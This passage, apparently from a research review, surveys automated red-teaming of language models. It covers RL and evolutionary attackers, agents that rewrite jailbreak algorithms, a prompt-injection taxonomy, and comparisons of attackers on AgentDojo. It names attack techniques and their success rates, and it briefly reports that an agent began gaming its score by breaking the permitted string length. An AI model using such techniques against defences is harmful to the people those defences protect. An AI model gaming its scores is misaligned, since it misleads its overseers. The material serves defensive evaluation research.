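Each of the three conditions was run only once, and chance makes a large difference early in training. The runs with the trained and frozen defenders had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their retention differed by 0.16 by the second. After 12 updates, retention was 0.891 with the trained defender and 0.496 with the frozen one, a gap that probably exaggerates the effect of freezing the defender. Tava's three earlier runs used the same setup as the trained-defender run, and their retention after 12 updates was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The frozen run is well below those too, but by much less.

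Tava ended the earlier runs after seeing that retention had dropped below 0.75, partly for budget reasons, so the confidence intervals make the results look more certain than they are. Both studies also used one classifier to judge success, with no human check, and one embedding model to measure variety.

Length explains part of the fall. Long attacks tended to lie closer together than short ones even before training, and training made the attacks longer. In the follow-up, the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention after 24 updates rose by 0.05 to 0.14, which removed about half of the loss in the run with the halved learning rate. The adjustment is rough because most of the later attacks fell into the longest band.

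A measure of word overlap showed no comparable fall. It compares the three-word sequences in two attacks, and a score of 1 means that they share none. The average score was 0.95 at the first update, and in every run it stayed between 2% below and 4% above that value. So the attacker wasn't copying itself word for word. This is consistent with the embedding result, because an attacker can keep the same opening and fictional frame while rewording nearly everything else. A shared four-word opening contains only two three-word sequences, so it barely changes the score.

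The number of kinds of attack the attacker lost is less clear. In one of the earlier runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across the seven kinds while embedding distances fell, because attacks of the same kind grew more alike. Retention is therefore a poor substitute for technique coverage, since an attacker can score badly on it and still use several techniques, with little variation within each.

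### The reward and the starting habits

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a reward based only on success favours neither varied nor repetitive outputs. An attacker that always sends the same working attack gets the same perfect score as one that spreads its attempts over a thousand working attacks of different kinds.

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model breaks the tie. If the model could represent any distribution, then as the penalty's weight approached zero the best policy would approach

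p*(y) = a(y) / A for each attack y that works, and 0 for every other

where a(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, and A is the total probability of all attacks that work. The failures disappear and the working attacks keep their original proportions.

Before training, the attacker wrote a working story to the soup chatbot on 2% of its attempts and a working message in Finnish on 0.02%. After ideal training, every attack would work, but 99 out of 100 would still be stories. Working stories earn no more reward than working Finnish messages. The imbalance comes only from how often the attacker produced each kind before training, and training doesn't correct it.

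Real models can't match this ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes training towards a small number of outputs. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which are correct, one policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the penalty is small enough, the second policy scores higher because its small gain in reliability outweighs its large loss of variety.

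The attacker's starting habits do not fully explain Tava's results. Hypothetical framing made up only 7% to 8% of all attacks in the first three updates, but it later overtook requests for another format among successful attacks. If training had only filtered out failures, the mix of successful attacks would have stayed roughly the same, with requests for another format well ahead. Since every success earned the same reward, the shift must have come from differences in how often attacks worked, from training amplifying those differences, or from luck. Luck probably mattered, since the three runs ended so differently.

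The attacker's starting habits still limited which attacks training could reinforce. Obfuscation and claims of authority never exceeded 3% of the successful attacks in an update. The attacker may have rarely written such attacks, or they may have failed against Phi-4-mini. Shares of successful attacks can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean the attacker had a blind spot.

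The attackers in the studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Tava were both built from Qwen2.5-14B, and both came to rely on fiction, despite different defenders and judges. Neither study compared the variety of attacks from attackers built from different models, so the reliance on fiction could reflect Qwen2.5-14B's habits or a weakness to fiction that most models share.

### What narrow attacks do to the defender

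A model trained against a repetitive attacker may remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a defender against such an attacker and tested it on several public sets of attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference. They also stopped training once the attacker no longer improved, because they thought the defender would otherwise overfit to the attacker's few strategies. But they didn't train a defender on more varied attacks for comparison, so their explanation is untested.

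Damianakis and Psounis cite a more alarming result, in which training made a defender worse. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to resist prompt injections, using a fixed set of old attacks and new ones from an attacker trained with GRPO. The new attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of one family of attacks that the training hadn't included rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or by about 21 of the 420 test cases.

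This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers one of five unseen attack families, and the average across all five fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so training helped overall but made results worse on this one family. Training also reduced the model's success on ordinary tasks with no attack present, from 61.9% to 49.5%. The figure compares the trained model only with the same model before training. To show that the narrowness of the attacks caused the worse result, He and colleagues would have needed to train a second defender on the same number of more varied attacks.

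They came closer to that in another experiment. They divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each. Over the five phases, the attacks grew closer to known strategies, and the success rate of an unseen type of attack against these defenders rose from 20% to 25%. When the attacker was also rewarded for unfamiliar strategies, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trends support their argument, though the success rates against the two final defenders differed by only five percentage points.

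Damianakis and Psounis collect further evidence for the same view. In one study of jailbreaks, covering more attack skills improved robustness to unseen attacks even when the number of training examples stayed the same. Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and found that early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. This gap is especially worrying because a test using only injections in tool results would have shown an improvement.

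Narrow training can also generalise well, however. SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, trains a model on two simple types of attack, and its developers reported that it resisted stronger, unfamiliar ones. He et al. tested its successor, Meta-SecAlign, on Qwen3-4B. It cut the average success rate of the five unseen attack families from 33.3% to 3.5%, and the average for six attackers that adapted to it from 32.1% to 12.5%. Meta-SecAlign clearly learned something more general than two attack templates, although other adaptive attackers have since broken it.

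A defender can also fail to learn even the narrow pattern. In Tava's follow-up, the defender that trained alongside the attacker learned to favour the refusal in nearly all of its recent training examples. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks got through in the last four updates, even though more than four in five of all its attacks began with the same four words. Each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks, and a longer update might have taught the defender to refuse the new attacks too.

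## Language models that mutate attacks or write attack algorithms

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, which can make a kind of attack it produced often early on dominate its later output. An evolutionary search changes only the pool of candidates and leaves the weights fixed, so it neither strengthens nor removes the model's habits.

### What the model does in each generation

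The language model usually edits one existing candidate or combines several, as in GPTFuzzer. *EvoMaestro* (2026) calls these operations mutation and crossover. Older evolutionary algorithms made random changes, which wasted many attempts but didn't favour ideas common in a model's training text.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, evolved attacks on agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each candidate is a written strategy for forging a misleading document. To create the first strategies, the attacker attacks each question several times under a generic instruction, and a language model compares the results and writes up what worked. In later rounds, a model revises an existing strategy after reading a summary of the questions on which it works and records of its successes and failures. When a language model judges that the new version covers the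 same questions as an old one, the new version replaces its parent only if it succeeds more often.

Wang and colleagues' design largely replaces the human bias in handwritten templates, which they wanted to avoid, with the model's bias. A model writes the first strategies, interprets the failures, proposes the changes and decides which strategies count as different. An attacker model biased toward stories could start the soup chatbot's pool with stories, attribute a refusal to an unconvincing story, and write a more convincing one.

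Selection can only keep attacks that the attacking model has already suggested. A message in Finnish would easily be kept, because it always works, but the model almost never suggests one.

### Mutation without selection

Candidates in a search may look alike because the model keeps proposing the same thing or because similar candidates keep being selected. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky isolated the first cause by removing selection in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026). They gave a model a small program that steers an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid answer, and repeated this 300 times. They ran 150 of these chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. They counted two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details, such as whether the agent turns left or right.

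In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures, so more than 93% of its mutations produced a structure it had already visited. The median chain visited about ten. A conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143.

The wording of the request greatly affected how many distinct structures the model produced. In repeated runs, it averaged 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". The second figure is low partly because the model was following the instruction, since a small change needn't alter the structure. But wordings with similar meanings also gave very different results, and most of the 50 wordings led to heavy repetition.

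The number of structures in a chain also varied across the seven models, from one for Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on. Models that repeated themselves under one wording tended to do so under the others. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain per model and wording in this comparison, in a toy programming language, and none of the models is among today's strongest. Repetition seems to be common in language-model mutation operators, but it isn't inevitable.

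The size of the starting program had little effect in that experiment, but when a score guides the search, the starting point can decide the outcome. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for what a language model can drop from its working memory when it reads a long text. A 500-step run that started from a rule unlike the good ones produced nothing that scored above 6.2, when a candidate needed 45 to pass the first test. At step 1,073, a 1,500-step run from another start found a rule that scored within about half a point of the best one. A mutation that dropped nothing then displaced it, because the scoring program wrongly gave that mutation an excellent score.

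The best rule came from a starting point that already scored about 91.2, and evolution added about 0.2. The researchers had chosen that starting point with help from the literature and earlier failed searches. Each of the two long searches ran only once, and a fairly small model wrote the edits. A stronger model might find improvements that this one couldn't.

### Agents that rewrite published attacks

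*Claudini* (March 2026) used coding agents to improve attack algorithms. These algorithms search for a short string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, makes a target model produce a chosen output. They need access to the target's internal calculations, so they work only on models whose weights the attacker has. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published algorithms and their results. It wrote a new version, ran it with a fixed amount of computing, read the score and tried again.

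One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 48%, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. In another experiment, agents developed algorithms for making three unrelated open models output random strings. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

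The researchers traced the improvements and found that agents mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted their settings. Most versions were simple readjustments. New ideas were rare and mainly concerned ways of getting the search unstuck. One of these, iterated local search, is an established optimization method that the paper cites to a 2003 handbook, so only its use in this kind of attack was new. Late in one run, after the agent had stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began gaming its score, for example by exceeding the permitted string length.

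Both agents did much better when they started with the full library of 33 earlier algorithms than when they started with only one. Loss is lower when the target is closer to producing the chosen output. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with one algorithm, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents could still search the internet in the restricted version, and Opus found another published method that way.

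The two runs against the safeguard model produced quite different combinations. On the random-string task, however, the two best agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), independently arrived at the same idea. The researchers suspect that this idea is a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve. The shared library or similar tendencies in the two models could also explain why both agents arrived at it.

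AutoRISE, in which an agent edits a program that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language, also relied heavily on familiar techniques. Three of the nine techniques in the starting program (role-play, planted examples and hypothetical framing) accounted for 90% of the successes during the search. Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE against four moderately resistant models and kept 200 successful prompts. On five other models, these prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, 17 percentage points more than the best existing collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2.

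In a run against two more resistant models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent then developed two others that produced 97% of the successes, one based on encoding the request and the other on a long series of harmless examples. Gautam and colleagues call these inventions, but the starting program already included encoding tricks and planted examples, and the agent's instructions contained a list of techniques and hints about frontier models. The run does show that an agent can switch techniques when its usual ones fail, though it has little reason to switch while they work.

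Adding techniques didn't necessarily make the attacks more varied. In the comparison against GPT-4.1, the agent that could add written templates but couldn't restructure the program created seven new techniques. Each made the attacks more novel for only one or two cycles, and diversity levelled off at about 0.40 no matter how large the library grew. This may be because the same two models turned all the templates into prompts.

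### The scaffold or the model

*Claudini* tentatively attributes the shortage of new ideas to its scaffold, the software around the model that controls what it can do at each step. The agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything, whereas a human researcher would try part of an idea, look at how it failed and adjust it. The paper reports no evidence of a fixed limit in the model itself.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of this, though it didn't test attacks. It compared an agent that could write and run up to ten small experiments before submitting a program for scoring with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't. In a task to develop a rule for packing items into bins, running experiments reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum from roughly 6% by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points with each of three models. On twelve problems that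 asked for the equation behind a set of data, the agent recovered the right structure in eleven with experiments and six without.

The equation results are more useful here because recovering an equation requires reaching a particular idea, whereas tuning alone can improve a score. But Peng and colleagues ran each equation problem only once, and the experimenting agent could also examine the data directly. They didn't measure whether the agent's ideas were new.

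The agent's memory also affects its results. In most evolutionary systems, a fixed rule chooses which earlier candidates to show the model. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent choose from a database of every past attempt. When the agent stalls or its context becomes too expensive, a new session starts with an empty context and the same database. After more than five candidates without progress, a reset raised both the chance of an improvement and its size, and in one run every improvement came right after a reset.

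Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that an agent becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning. A reset doesn't change the weights, so if the effect is real, some of the repetition comes from the context and not from a fixed limit in the model. The agent helped decide when to end a session, so the evidence doesn't come from a clean experiment. The evidence is also about better scores in engineering and mathematics, which can improve without a new idea.

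Advice from a second agent also helped. The researchers copied a search at 15 points and continued each copy with advice from an agent that had read the earlier transcripts. The advised agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of cases, compared with 33% for the agent without advice. The adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the searcher was the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the benefit may come as much from the adviser's ability as from its fresh view of the search.

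In a direct comparison of scaffolds using Opus 4.6, the main model in *Claudini*, AgentDiscover did better than four other systems on seven of eleven optimization tasks and tied with the best on the other four. The scaffold can clearly limit this model's results, but redesigning it doesn't reliably improve them. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 scaffolds on 12 combinations of model and problem and found none that was reliably best. Elaborate evolutionary scaffolds often did worse than simpler ones. The 30 scaffolds differed mainly in how they chose and stored candidates, and none let an agent run the search itself.

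The model's own tendencies still matter. On the random-string task in *Claudini*, Opus reached a loss of 0.12, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, reached 1.06 and 1.89 in much the same loop, although the agents used different coding tools. The models in the mutation chains also differed greatly, even without selection. So the scaffold convincingly explains why scores weren't higher, but whether it explains why new ideas were rare remains untested. A proper test would run the same attack-writing agent with and without small experiments and context resets, and have experts judge blind whether its ideas are new.

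### What a high score leaves out

A search can produce better solutions while covering fewer kinds of them. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked 15 models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, through evolutionary searches on eight tasks. The best optimizers made frequent small improvements and focused on an increasingly small region of possible solutions. The novelty of a model's candidates didn't predict its final score, so a good score is weak evidence of how widely the model searched.

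In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent states a hypothesis about why a target is vulnerable before testing it, and a separate critic regularly checks the collected hypotheses for weak reasoning and gaps in coverage. Most of the critic's benefit did not show in the success rate during the search. Removing the critic lowered that rate only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the success rate on new cases, with one attempt each, fell by 17.8 percentage points.

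Family trees like those in *Claudini* are good evidence of recombination, because the researchers can match each part of an algorithm to the library. They are weaker evidence of novelty, since an idea missing from the library may still be in the model's training data. Recombination can also be very effective. An algorithm got a perfect score against Meta-SecAlign, which means it found a working string of tokens for each of 50 cases. The score doesn't measure how Meta-SecAlign would respond to a planted instruction in plain English, because the search didn't include any.

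With a complete log of proposals, including the rejected ones, the grocer could see that no message was in Finnish, but he would still have to think of Finnish himself. He would then have to try Finnish messages on the chatbot to learn whether its defence fails against them.

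## Which techniques different attack methods reach on the same target

A published list of attack techniques could have suggested other languages to the grocer before he thought of Finnish. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compiled such a list for prompt injections, called PIAtlas. They then built AutoPI, an attacker that works through the list, and in November 2026 compared it with three other attackers on the same target.

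### A list of ways to build an injection

PIAtlas sorts injections only by how the attacker builds the planted text, regardless of the attacker's goal or whether the text arrives in an email or on a web page. Its six classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it encounters. In this account, the model reads the text, works out where it came from, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, considers the situation and chooses a form for its reply. Each class corresponds to one of these steps, and an attacker can interfere with any of them without changing the request.

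| Class | What the attacker changes | One technique in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Adding a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating a tool's output |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Switching language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Fiction |
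| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Ruling out a refusal |

The six classes contain 34 techniques, which divide into 131 sub-techniques. The number of classes is a judgement call, and Damianakis and Psounis say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. They went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, though they judged the fit themselves.

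They also had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks. On a sample of 300 records, its labels agreed closely with those of the first author, who worked without seeing them. Four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences (AgentDojo, AgentDyn, InjecAgent and ASB) each cover only two to four of the six classes, counting a class as covered if at least 5% of the benchmark's templates use it. None of the four has any templates with scenario framing, so a defence could fail to stop attacks framed as fiction and still get a perfect score on all of them.

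People attacking a live defence used a very different mix of techniques. In a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to trick a simulated email assistant, 69% of the templates used obfuscation, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Only about 2% of the submissions to this and another competition achieved their goal, so the 69% mostly shows how often people tried obfuscation rather than how often it worked.

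The gaps are in the benchmarks' ready-made templates. An attacker that writes its own injections can use any technique in the same scenarios, and the comparison with AutoPI tests how many it actually uses.

### Four attackers on one target

AutoPI starts with the benchmark's own template. If that fails, Qwen3.6-35B, an open Alibaba model, writes one short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the published ones plus an extra entry), given a definition and usually an example. It then uses a judge's diagnosis to rework each failed injection up to three times in the same style. The search stops at the first success, after at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

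Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with three attackers designed to succeed as often as possible. One was Climbing the Hill, the small model that Yin and colleagues trained against a series of increasingly robust targets.

The second, PIMiner, comes from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a written library of strategies, which starts empty. For each scenario, one agent picks up to three strategies from the library, and another writes an injection and revises it after each failure. After all the scenarios, a third agent reads the results, adds new strategies and notes where the old ones failed.

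The third comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). A language model receives a ranking of earlier injections, proposes reasons why some did better, and writes a new one by revising a high-ranking injection, combining two, or trying another strategy from a short list. *AutoDojo* describes this as in effect an evolutionary search in which the language model makes the mutations. When scores stop improving, the system forces a change of strategy. It searches for one injection that works for every user request that leads the agent to the same text, so many of its successful injections have the same wording by design.

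All four attacked an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. To measure technique coverage, Damianakis and Psounis took each attacker's first successful injection in every scenario where it had one. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each injection in three separate calls, without being told which attacker had written it or which technique AutoPI had asked for. A technique counted if at least two of the calls identified it.

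### More techniques, fewer broken scenarios

| Attacker | Techniques reached, of 34 | Scenarios broken at equal cost | The same, without the office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweeping the list | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, reworking the benchmark's template | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | Not run | 62.2% |

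The equal-compute comparison allotted each attacker as much compute as AutoPI's full sweep used, including any training. That allowed about 32 attempts per scenario for PIMiner, whose agents write at length, and 41 for Climbing the Hill. AutoDojo used about three times its allotment. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each had 100 attempts, so the compute limit doesn't explain why they covered fewer techniques.

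Climbing the Hill was far better than AutoPI's sweep at breaking scenarios, but it reached ten fewer techniques. Its first attempt alone broke 42.6% of the scenarios, about as many as the sweep broke in up to 529 attempts.

Attackers can rank differently on success rate and coverage. Success rate is the share of scenarios an attacker breaks with at least one technique, and coverage is the share of techniques with which it breaks at least one scenario. Out of 100 scenarios, one attacker might break 90, all with the same technique. Another might use ten techniques and break a different four scenarios with each, which gives it higher coverage but a success rate of only 40%.

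An attacker rewarded for success gains from a second technique only in scenarios where the first one fails. Counting only the first success lowers the measured coverage of techniques further, because once an authority claim works in a scenario, no other technique is recorded for it, even if flattery or fiction would also have worked.

Over 99% of the successful attacks in Climbing the Hill claimed authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to comply. The attacker model may not favor these techniques by itself, because Yin and colleagues instructed it to sound authoritative and urgent throughout training. The targets also shaped its style. In the one scenario for which they print examples, the attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini wrote orders in capital letters that cancelled the user's task, while the attackers trained against stronger models kept the user's task and presented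 the attacker's goal as a step that had to come first.

The other two attackers also relied on a few techniques. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's.

### What each attacker missed

PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo together reached 28 techniques. AutoPI's sweep reached the other six, including encoding, fiction and language switching. In one travel scenario that the benchmark's template hadn't broken, AutoPI succeeded by writing the whole instruction in French. The target was vulnerable to language switching, but the other three methods, all capable attackers, recorded no success with it.

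Each of the 34 techniques therefore appeared in a successful injection by at least one attacker. PIMiner missed twelve, and the other two missed thirteen each. If their misses were independent and every technique were equally easy to miss, the three would have missed about two techniques in common (12 × 13 × 13 / 34²). They actually missed six in common. The labels cover only successes, so they can't show whether the three attackers tried French and failed or never tried it.

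AutoPI's sweep had gaps as well. Fragmentation (splitting the instruction into pieces), rewording and emotional appeals each worked for another attacker but never for the sweep. The sweep had opportunities to succeed with them, because more than 500 scenarios were still unbroken after it had gone through the list. A likely reason it didn't is that it requests one sub-technique at a time. Its successful injections carried about two sub-technique labels each, compared with five or six for the other attackers. An emotional appeal, for example, may work only when combined with other techniques.

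A label shows that a successful injection contains a technique, but that technique may not have helped it succeed. If an injection claims authority, adds a step to the user's task and appeals to the agent's feelings, it gets all three labels, even if only the added step mattered. To find out which techniques mattered, someone would have to remove them one at a time and run the injection again.

### Whether the list favours its own attacker

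AutoPI uses PIAtlas to plan its search, and PIAtlas also provides the score, which gives AutoPI some advantage over the other methods. Hiding the requested sub-technique from the labellers reduces this bias. Only 73% of the sweep's labelled successes showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had requested, so it didn't get credit just for requesting one. But hiding the request doesn't help an attacker that invents something outside the 34 techniques, because PIAtlas has no category for it.

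An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. In one of two further checks, Damianakis and Psounis therefore drew random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques per sample. AutoPI's sweep still led with 22.9, but only narrowly over PIMiner with 20.4, followed by AutoDojo with 18.9 and Climbing the Hill with 16.5.

Part of the reason is that about a quarter of the sweep's successes came from the benchmark's template on the first attempt, and those all use the same techniques. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the template breaks and drew 132 successes from each attacker, the sweep averaged 26.0 techniques, against 20.8 for PIMiner. Much of the remaining lead comes from techniques that worked only a few times. AutoPI's scenario framing, for example, succeeded 16 times in total, across four techniques. Those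 16 successes would be useful for compiling a list of weaknesses, but they are weak evidence of how the target responds to a typical attack.

The other check, which doesn't use the taxonomy, measures how far apart an attacker's successful injections lie in an embedding model after the goal and names in each text are masked. The sweep's average distance was 0.47, compared with 0.45 for PIMiner, 0.32 for Climbing the Hill and 0.26 for AutoDojo. But with a different embedding model, PIMiner came first and Climbing the Hill was about level with the sweep. The sweep led with both models only on the scenarios that the template doesn't break. The evidence that AutoPI's injections are more varied is therefore good on those scenarios, where it had to write its own, and mixed overall.

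The labelling may have put the other attackers at a slight disadvantage. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, so the researchers had to exclude 10% of the scenarios PIMiner had broken and 5% of those Climbing the Hill had broken. They excluded no more than three scenarios from any other run.

### When successes are scarce

Too few attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, to rank the attackers. AutoPI's sweep broke six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it ran. The benchmark's template broke four on its own. The paper's abstract reports a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the other attackers', a difference of one or two scenarios. It also reports class coverage 25% to 400% higher, based on five classes for the sweep, four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for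 AutoDojo. Four to six successes per attacker are too few to compare coverage this finely.

On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, the order of the technique counts reverses. In samples of eight successes against Qwen3.6-35B, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI's sweep 8.8. PIMiner uses about five techniques in each injection and the sweep uses fewer than two, so small samples favour PIMiner. The order is the same on AgentDojo in samples that small, and the sweep takes the lead there only from about 60 successes. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of successes it is based on.

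The attacker model's training also limited the sweep on IPI Arena. Qwen3.6-35B declined some of the goals, so it produced no usable injection on 24% of attempts, and naming a technique in the instructions didn't help in those cases.

### The search or the model

The comparison is much more informative about search design than about attacker priors, because all four attackers used Qwen models. Qwen3.6-35B wrote the injections for AutoPI, PIMiner and AutoDojo, and Climbing the Hill was built from the smaller Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues normally run PIMiner on Claude Opus 4.7. If Qwen models share a tendency to avoid some kind of attack, all four attackers could have it, and these results would not reveal it.

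Keeping the model fixed makes the effect of the search easier to see. AutoPI can skip the list and spend its attempts reworking the benchmark's template. With the same model and 529 attempts, this broke 67.0% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the sweep, but reached only 20 techniques, and 99% of the successes kept at least one technique from the template. All 20 had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The sweep had reached 24 by that point and went on to find seven more.

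So the model could write working injections with at least eleven techniques that it never succeeded with when it started from the template. Naming a technique in the instructions presumably makes the model much more likely to use it. An attacker model that succeeds with only a few techniques may therefore still be able to use others.

Search designs can also transfer one model's discoveries to another. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library, which they had compiled with Claude, to six attacker models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. They take this to mean that different attackers can reuse the library's knowledge. This helps anyone who wants stronger attacks, but two evaluators who use the same library may test much the same things, even if their attacker models come from different companies.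 According to Damianakis and Psounis, two of the library's seven strategies supply about 80% of its examples.

### Counting vulnerabilities instead of techniques

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, mainly at Google, October 2026) shows a similar split between success and variety. The system chooses its own goals. It first maps the target agent's tools and the places where outsiders can plant text. One prompted model, the explorer, then proposes tests in untried areas, while another, the exploiter, revises tests that nearly succeeded and extends those that did.

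Each test specifies a harmful consequence, an injection method and where the text is planted. A combination of the three counts as one unique vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. The exploiter alone succeeded slightly more often than the explorer alone, but it found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the explorer found 81. Together they found 96 and succeeded on 52.4% of their tests, both higher than either achieved alone.

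The gap between 24 and 81 is partly a result of the experimental setup. On its own, the exploiter could work only on candidates from the initial survey of the agent, so it had little chance to find anything unexpected. The success rates are also based on tests that the system chose itself, and an explorer that deliberately looks for untried areas will probably choose harder ones.

ASPIRE's 96 unique vulnerabilities are combinations of 43 consequences, 40 places and only six methods, so they aren't 96 different techniques. The count mostly reflects what can go wrong and where, while PIAtlas deals with how the attacker words and structures the text. The grocer might learn from ASPIRE that planted text can make his bot change an order, send an email or delete a recipe, but not that the same attacks work in Finnish.

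Which defence looks best also depends on whether it is judged by attack success rate or by the number of unique vulnerabilities it removes. He et al. tested ASPIRE against three published defences. PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0% on AgentDojo, and removed 12 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities. MELON lowered the rate only to 51.0% on AgentDojo but removed 18. All six methods still worked against every defence.

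In a small test, He and colleagues also ran ASPIRE with four different attacker models while keeping its design fixed. They scored how evenly the vulnerabilities were spread across methods and across consequences, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. All four models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 across methods, but their scores across consequences ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The method scores may be so similar because ASPIRE suggests methods to every model at the start. They also don't show which methods each model favoured, so two models with opposite favourites could score the same.

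## What changes when another model, or a person, does the attacking

All four attackers in AutoPI's comparison were Qwen models, so the results can't show what a non-Qwen model would have found. A direct test keeps the target and search loop fixed and changes only the attacker. At least six studies have done this, including Chao et al., Wang et al. and He et al. They mainly report how often each attacker succeeded, and none seems to have measured how much the attacks found by different models overlap.

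The largest of these studies, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), paired 22 attacker models with 29 targets, giving more than 600 combinations. The attackers used PAIR and three other published methods to try to get the targets to comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. A separate classifier checked every reply, and an attack counted as successful for a given request if any of up to 25 attempts worked. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their safety training.

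They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the typical relation to the success rate s is

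ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

The formula predicts that an attacker that scores the same as its target will break about 31% of the requests. The best attackers in the study scored about 0.62, and the formula predicts that they will break 68% of the requests against a target that scores 0.40 and 5% against one that scores 0.85. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, and the researchers left them out of this fit.

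Attack success also correlated more strongly with exam results in the social sciences than in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion helps. The judge that guided the search mattered less. When the researchers swapped judges for two of the attackers, a better judge ranked better attacks first, but the chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked barely changed.

None of this shows which weaknesses an attacker found. Two attackers that each break 25 of the 50 requests might break the same 25, or all 50 between them. Even a list of the broken requests would show only what each attacker obtained, not how, since one attacker could use flattery and another fiction to get the same answer. The methods' instructions also contain examples written by people, which probably makes the attackers more alike.

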